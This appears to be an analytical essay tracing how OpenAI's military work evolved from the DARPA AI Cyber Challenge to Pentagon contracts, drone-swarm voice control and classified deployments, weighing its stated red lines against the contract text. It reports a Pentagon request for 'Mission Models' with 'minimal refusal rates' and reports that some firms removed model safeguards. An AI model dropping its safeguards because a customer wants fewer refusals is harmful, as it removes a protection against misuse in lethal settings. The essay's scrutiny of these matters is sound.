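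DARPA anticipated this problem when it made a patch worth three times as much as a proof. Even the best combination in Team Atlanta's 2026 retest produced faulty patches about 20% of the time, and the worst did so about 40% of the time. These patches passed every automatic check, so only a person reading the code could catch them. Results are worse on harder problems. In 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities*, only 26% of patches removed the flaw without causing other problems, and only 31% did when the models had fully correct guidance. 1Password sells security software, but it has published its data and tools so others can check the result.

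### The risk of helping attackers

The same methods could help attackers, because an input that crashes a program can be the first step toward breaking into it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could adapt the published systems to write attacks, or exploit one of the real flaws before users receive the fix.

They reply that these systems repair flaws as well as find them, so defenders who use them first can fix a flaw before anyone exploits it. The organizers also reported the real flaws privately and withheld the details until a fix was out or 90 days had passed. Keeping the systems secret would probably not have stopped a well-funded attacker from building something similar, and it would have left volunteer maintainers without them.

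This reply is convincing only where fixes arrive quickly. An attacker needs one working flaw, while a defender needs a correct patch, a maintainer to accept it and users to install it. Maintainers can act quickly, as those of aiohttp, a Python networking library, did when they fixed eight reported issues within hours during the project with OpenAI. But hospitals and utilities often run customized equipment that makes patches hard to test, and some of it cannot be patched at all. For them, a published fix may mainly show attackers where the flaw is.

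## Whether OpenAI's later military work resembled the DARPA example

When OpenAI cited its DARPA work in January 2024, it also said that nobody could use its tools to harm people, develop weapons, conduct communications surveillance, injure others or destroy property, according to its statement in Engadget. The DARPA work fit easily within those limits. It was also defensive and unclassified, OpenAI donated its share, and the finalists had to publish their systems. By the end of 2026 OpenAI was still doing cyber defense, but it had also taken on paid and classified military work, some of it close to combat.

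### From securing software to stopping drones

In October 2024, OpenAI still gave DARPA as its first example of national security work that suited its mission. OpenAI (2024) also suggested future uses such as logistics, translation and reducing civilian harm, and promised a formal internal review of each one. It repeated the bans on harming people, destroying property and developing weapons, but left out the ban on communications surveillance.

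OpenAI's models were already reaching more sensitive customers through other companies. Fortune (2024) reported that Microsoft and the data-analysis company Palantir had formed a partnership centered on GPT-4 to serve US defense and intelligence agencies in classified environments.

On December 4, 2024, OpenAI announced a partnership with Anduril, a company that makes military drones and air defenses. Anduril (2024) said the companies would train models on Anduril's library of data on drone threats to help US and allied forces "detect, assess and respond to potentially lethal aerial threats in real-time".

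This work was defensive, like the DARPA project, and few people would object to protecting soldiers from an incoming drone. But air defense often involves destroying things. If a model flags a radar track as hostile, an operator might shoot the object down. A correct flag would help destroy an enemy's property and perhaps save lives, but if the object was a small passenger plane, the model's mistake would help kill the people on board. By comparison, a bad patch in the AI Cyber Challenge only broke a test copy of a program.

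Some employees raised similar worries on internal forums, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI leadership defends military use of AI against internal criticism*, which summarizes reporting by the Washington Post. They asked how OpenAI would stop anyone from using the technology against crewed aircraft, and one accused the company of playing down what it meant to work with a weapons maker. Others supported the deal. Executives replied that the work was purely defensive. The employees' question was reasonable, since Anduril's announcement, though focused on drones, also listed "legacy manned platforms" among the threats.

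### The $200 million contract and a new approval rule

According to Crouse's *OpenAI Signs $200M Defense Department Deal* (2025), OpenAI accepted a $200 million Defense Department contract on June 17, 2025. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) is based on more than 400 pages of records that the outlet obtained by suing the government. It dates the contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI to July 2025 and gives $200 million as the maximum for each. OpenAI probably signed before the other three.

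The companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The planned uses ranged from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting". Cybersecurity was one of the areas listed for refining the models, along with intelligence analysis and autonomous systems. The department could brief them on its missions and plans, and the companies would advise it on AI strategy, join simulated exercises and forecast the risks of future models. Khlaaf, who had criticized the 2024 rewrite and was now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, saw a conflict of interest in letting companies judge the dangers of their own products.

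Sophia Goodfriend, a research fellow at the University of Cambridge, told The Intercept that engineers were working "in lockstep" with the department on systems for "surveillance, targeting, and killing". The published contract language doesn't confirm this. "Autonomous systems" could mean armed drones or driverless supply trucks, and the government redacted much of the detail. Either way, OpenAI was now working to give the military an advantage, which is quite different from donating credits to teams that repaired public software.

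OpenAI changed its usage policy again on October 29, 2025. The new version bans "weapons development, procurement, or use" and any national security or intelligence work "without our review and approval". This is stricter for ordinary customers than the January 2024 text, because even harmless national security work now needs permission. What an approved partner may do depends on OpenAI's review, and the policy doesn't give the criteria for that review.

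### ChatGPT for "all lawful uses"

On February 9, 2026, OpenAI said it would put a version of ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, the Defense Department's internal AI platform for 3 million military and civilian staff. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) described the step as "building on" existing work that included the DARPA collaboration. The service was for unclassified tasks such as summarizing policy documents, drafting contracts and helping with planning. Its safeguards would support "all lawful uses".

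Albergotti (2026) reports in *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* that, under that phrase, OpenAI could not impose its own restrictions on what the department did. The company spent months considering whether its employees would accept this. But OpenAI kept ChatGPT's standard safeguards, so the model could still refuse a request the contract allowed. Google and xAI had removed some of their own safeguards.

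In practice, this was probably the later project closest to DARPA's in risk, because most of the listed tasks are office work, but the permission was much wider than those tasks. The service took more than six months to arrive. Lopez's article for the Pentagon's news service, *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, reported its launch at the end of August.

### Spoken orders for drone swarms

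In January 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office in Silicon Valley, offered $100 million in prizes for software that would let one person command a group of unmanned vehicles in plain language. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) reported that OpenAI had partnered with two defense companies that the Pentagon chose to compete. Unnamed sources said OpenAI's models would only turn spoken commands into digital instructions, and would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or have authority over targets. OpenAI said the project complied with its usage policy, according to Metz and Eastland's *OpenAI gives Pentagon AI model access after Anthropic dustup*.

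The Decoder reported that defense officials wanted to restrict generative AI to translating orders, which is different from choosing targets. But the translation can still matter a lot. Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* (2026) includes a sample command for vehicles to hold position and wait "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". If a model misplaces that line, it changes when the vehicles act, even though it has no authority over targets.

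Google, another supporter of the AI Cyber Challenge, also won a place in the Pentagon's drone swarm contest. It withdrew on February 11 after an internal ethics review, according to Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026).

### The classified-network agreement

On February 27, 2026, OpenAI agreed to deploy its models on the Defense Department's classified networks. Hours earlier, the department had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company insisted on contractual bans on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) announced three "red lines" against using the models for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, or making high-stakes automated decisions, such as social credit scores, and published part of the contract.

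The contract lets the department use the system "for all lawful purposes", but bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". OpenAI's red line has no conditions, whereas this clause applies only where existing rules already require a person to control the weapon.

Metz and Eastland point out that Pentagon policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but doesn't specify how much judgment is enough. An officer might choose an area, a time limit and a type of vehicle, then let drones pick which vehicles to strike. If the department considers the officer's choices sufficient, the clause would not forbid the attack.

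OpenAI relies on other safeguards to prevent this. The models run only in the cloud, and OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on an "edge" device, meaning a computer in or near the weapon. OpenAI also controls the filters around its models, and its security-cleared staff help oversee their use. The cloud restriction does make a system easier to cut off. But Metz and Eastland note that cloud networks can run automated decision-making too, and a drone with a working data link could presumably take instructions from a distant model. The restriction also applies only to this agreement. According to the guidance for the drone contest, the contest's software might eventually have to run without the cloud.

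Another dispute is whether later rule changes would loosen the contract's limits. OpenAI says they would not, because the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules as they stand today. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a blog post that draws on readers' legal research, argues that current law has wide loopholes and that the department can change many of the rules itself. The published text only partly supports OpenAI. Its testing requirement cites the January 2023 weapons directive by date, but its clause on human control refers only to "Department policy". Unpublished parts of the contract may be clearer.

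OpenAI and the department strengthened the surveillance terms on March 2. The original text barred only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, as defined by existing law. The amendment bars the department from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including surveillance using personal data that the government buys, such as location records from a data broker. OpenAI also said that intelligence agencies within the department, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement.

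The amendment closed a real gap, but because it says "intentionally," it may not cover Americans' messages that the military collects while spying on foreigners. It also protects only Americans. OpenAI's January 2024 statement ruled out communications surveillance without mentioning nationality, while the contract allows private information to be handled for foreign intelligence.

OpenAI's engineers may also work in "warfighting support settings", according to contract records obtained by The Intercept. These settings include combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US military operations. OpenAI counts its engineers among the safeguards, but their job is also to help the military use its models. The government completely redacted a section of the records called "System Oversight". In May the department announced agreements covering classified networks with a larger group of companies,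 including OpenAI, for "lawful operational use", according to The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"*.

The February deal divided OpenAI's staff. Gizmodo reported that shortly before the announcement, 96 employees had urged the company to keep refusing to allow domestic mass surveillance and killing without human oversight. Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior member of the robotics team, resigned over the deal, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026). Altman called the deal "definitely rushed".

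### The July 2026 principles

In July, OpenAI published principles for its national security partnerships that permit uses well beyond the DARPA example. They do not rule out offensive military operations, because OpenAI thinks the same capability can be offensive or defensive depending on its purpose. Uses related to targeting are "not categorically disallowed", though they require closer scrutiny. A person need not approve every action a system takes, but must make informed decisions about the type of target, the area and the time limit. The principles could therefore allow the imaginary drone attack if the officer had made those decisions properly.

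The principles still rule out help with war crimes, mass domestic surveillance, and systems that choose and attack targets without appropriate human authorization. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), published the same day, says the red lines in the February agreement are consistent with these principles. That seems right only if the red line on using AI to "direct autonomous weapons systems" refers to directing them without enough human judgment. Otherwise, it forbids some uses that the principles would allow.

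Press coverage can obscure this difference. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) attributes the unconditional ban on directing autonomous weapons to the principles, but the wording comes from the contract limits in the accompanying post. The headline also goes further than the article, which says Zier leads national security strategic initiatives. She was previously deputy chief of staff to the secretary of defense.

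OpenAI also hired Dan Driscoll in November 2026, two months after he resigned as Army secretary. In *OpenAI's hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation* (Rogelberg, 2026), Gwanhoo Lee of American University said such appointments were meant to strengthen the company's government business. They may also give OpenAI people who understand how military rules work in practice.

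### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

In September 2026, The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* described a contract document labeled P00003. The document required OpenAI to test and refine "Mission Models", which it defined as models built for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the government had agreed to an expanded version of P00003 in a separate document signed on February 6.

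OpenAI denied accepting the phrase. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the document appeared to be an earlier draft and that the department had removed the wording after OpenAI rejected it.

The government's account changed several times. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then took that back hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. A Pentagon official suggested it might be a draft but said he wasn't sure. Days later the lawyer said it was not the final version and promised the correct one, without giving a date. Finally, a Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase was not in any "active" contract with OpenAI, which is a narrower claim than OpenAI's that it had never agreed to such language.

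The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and nothing it received was marked as a draft, which is some evidence against OpenAI's account. The signed February 6 document doesn't settle the matter because it doesn't show which text of P00003 OpenAI had accepted. The February 27 contract has a section with the same heading, but the government redacted its contents. Releasing the signed version of P00003 would resolve most of the dispute.

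The phrase is also ambiguous. Khlaaf thought it probably meant "little or no safeguards", but it could mean a model that doesn't refuse routine military questions, such as how to store ammunition safely. Either way, the document shows that the department wanted fewer refusals. That matters because OpenAI treats its models' safeguards as a protection separate from the contract.

### How well the limits hold

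The later projects differ from the DARPA work in several ways at once:

| Work | Purpose | Setting | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Cyber Challenge, 2023–2025 | Repairing open-source software | Unclassified; systems published | OpenAI donated credits |
| Anduril, 2024 | Defending troops from drones | Military air defense | Business partnership |
| Prototype contract, 2025 | Logistics, intelligence, cybersecurity, "warfighting" | Classified and unclassified briefings | Up to $200 million |
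| GenAI.mil, 2026 | Mainly office work; "all lawful uses" | Unclassified | Government contract |
| Drone contest, 2026 | Turning speech into drone instructions | Battlefield | $100 million prize fund |
| Classified networks, 2026 | "All lawful purposes" | Classified; cloud only | Expansion of the 2025 contract |

OpenAI says it has kept its important limits while working more closely with the military. It argues that it can end the contract if the department breaks the terms, and that its filters and cleared staff give it protection that a written policy alone would not. It also argues that elected governments, not companies, should make the hardest decisions about military AI, and it supports legislation on the riskiest uses. Its defensive work has also grown. By July 2026 it had cyber defense partnerships with countries including Australia, Japan and Germany. These partnerships resemble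 the DARPA project much more than the drone contest does.

Critics doubt that these limits can restrain the military in practice. Goodfriend said the records cast "some doubt" on them. Altman told employees in March that OpenAI doesn't "get to make operational decisions" about the Pentagon's use of its technology, according to Good Morning America's *OpenAI can't 'make operational decisions' on military's use of tech, CEO says* (2026). The contract also relies on the department's own testing and oversight, but the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, reports that the Pentagon has sharply cut back testing of major weapons and assessment of risks to civilians. OpenAI's filters might still catch a prohibited request, but outsiders cannot check whether they do.

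The critics have a stronger case about the DARPA example than about enforcement. In January 2024, OpenAI said it wanted to help secure software, and Makanju said it might also help prevent suicides among veterans. Neither example would have led a reader to expect that the company would help relay spoken orders to drone swarms or consider requests to help with targeting.

### What the later work reveals about 2024

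None of this proves that OpenAI's leaders had such work in mind when they deleted the ban. The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses" came about two years later, under a different administration and when models were much more capable. OpenAI describes its July 2026 principles as "an evolution in our approach" and says it held back from an earlier classified contract because its safeguards weren't ready. These are the company's own accounts, but the repeated changes to its rules fit a gradual shift at least as well as a fixed plan.

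The events of 2024 are more informative because they are closer to the decision. OpenAI was pitching its products to the military by October and announced the Anduril deal less than eleven months after the rewrite. It was therefore probably interested in a wider range of military work from early on, though not necessarily in targeting or classified operations. Internal messages from late 2023, when the company was drafting the new policy, would be much better evidence of its intentions than any later contract.
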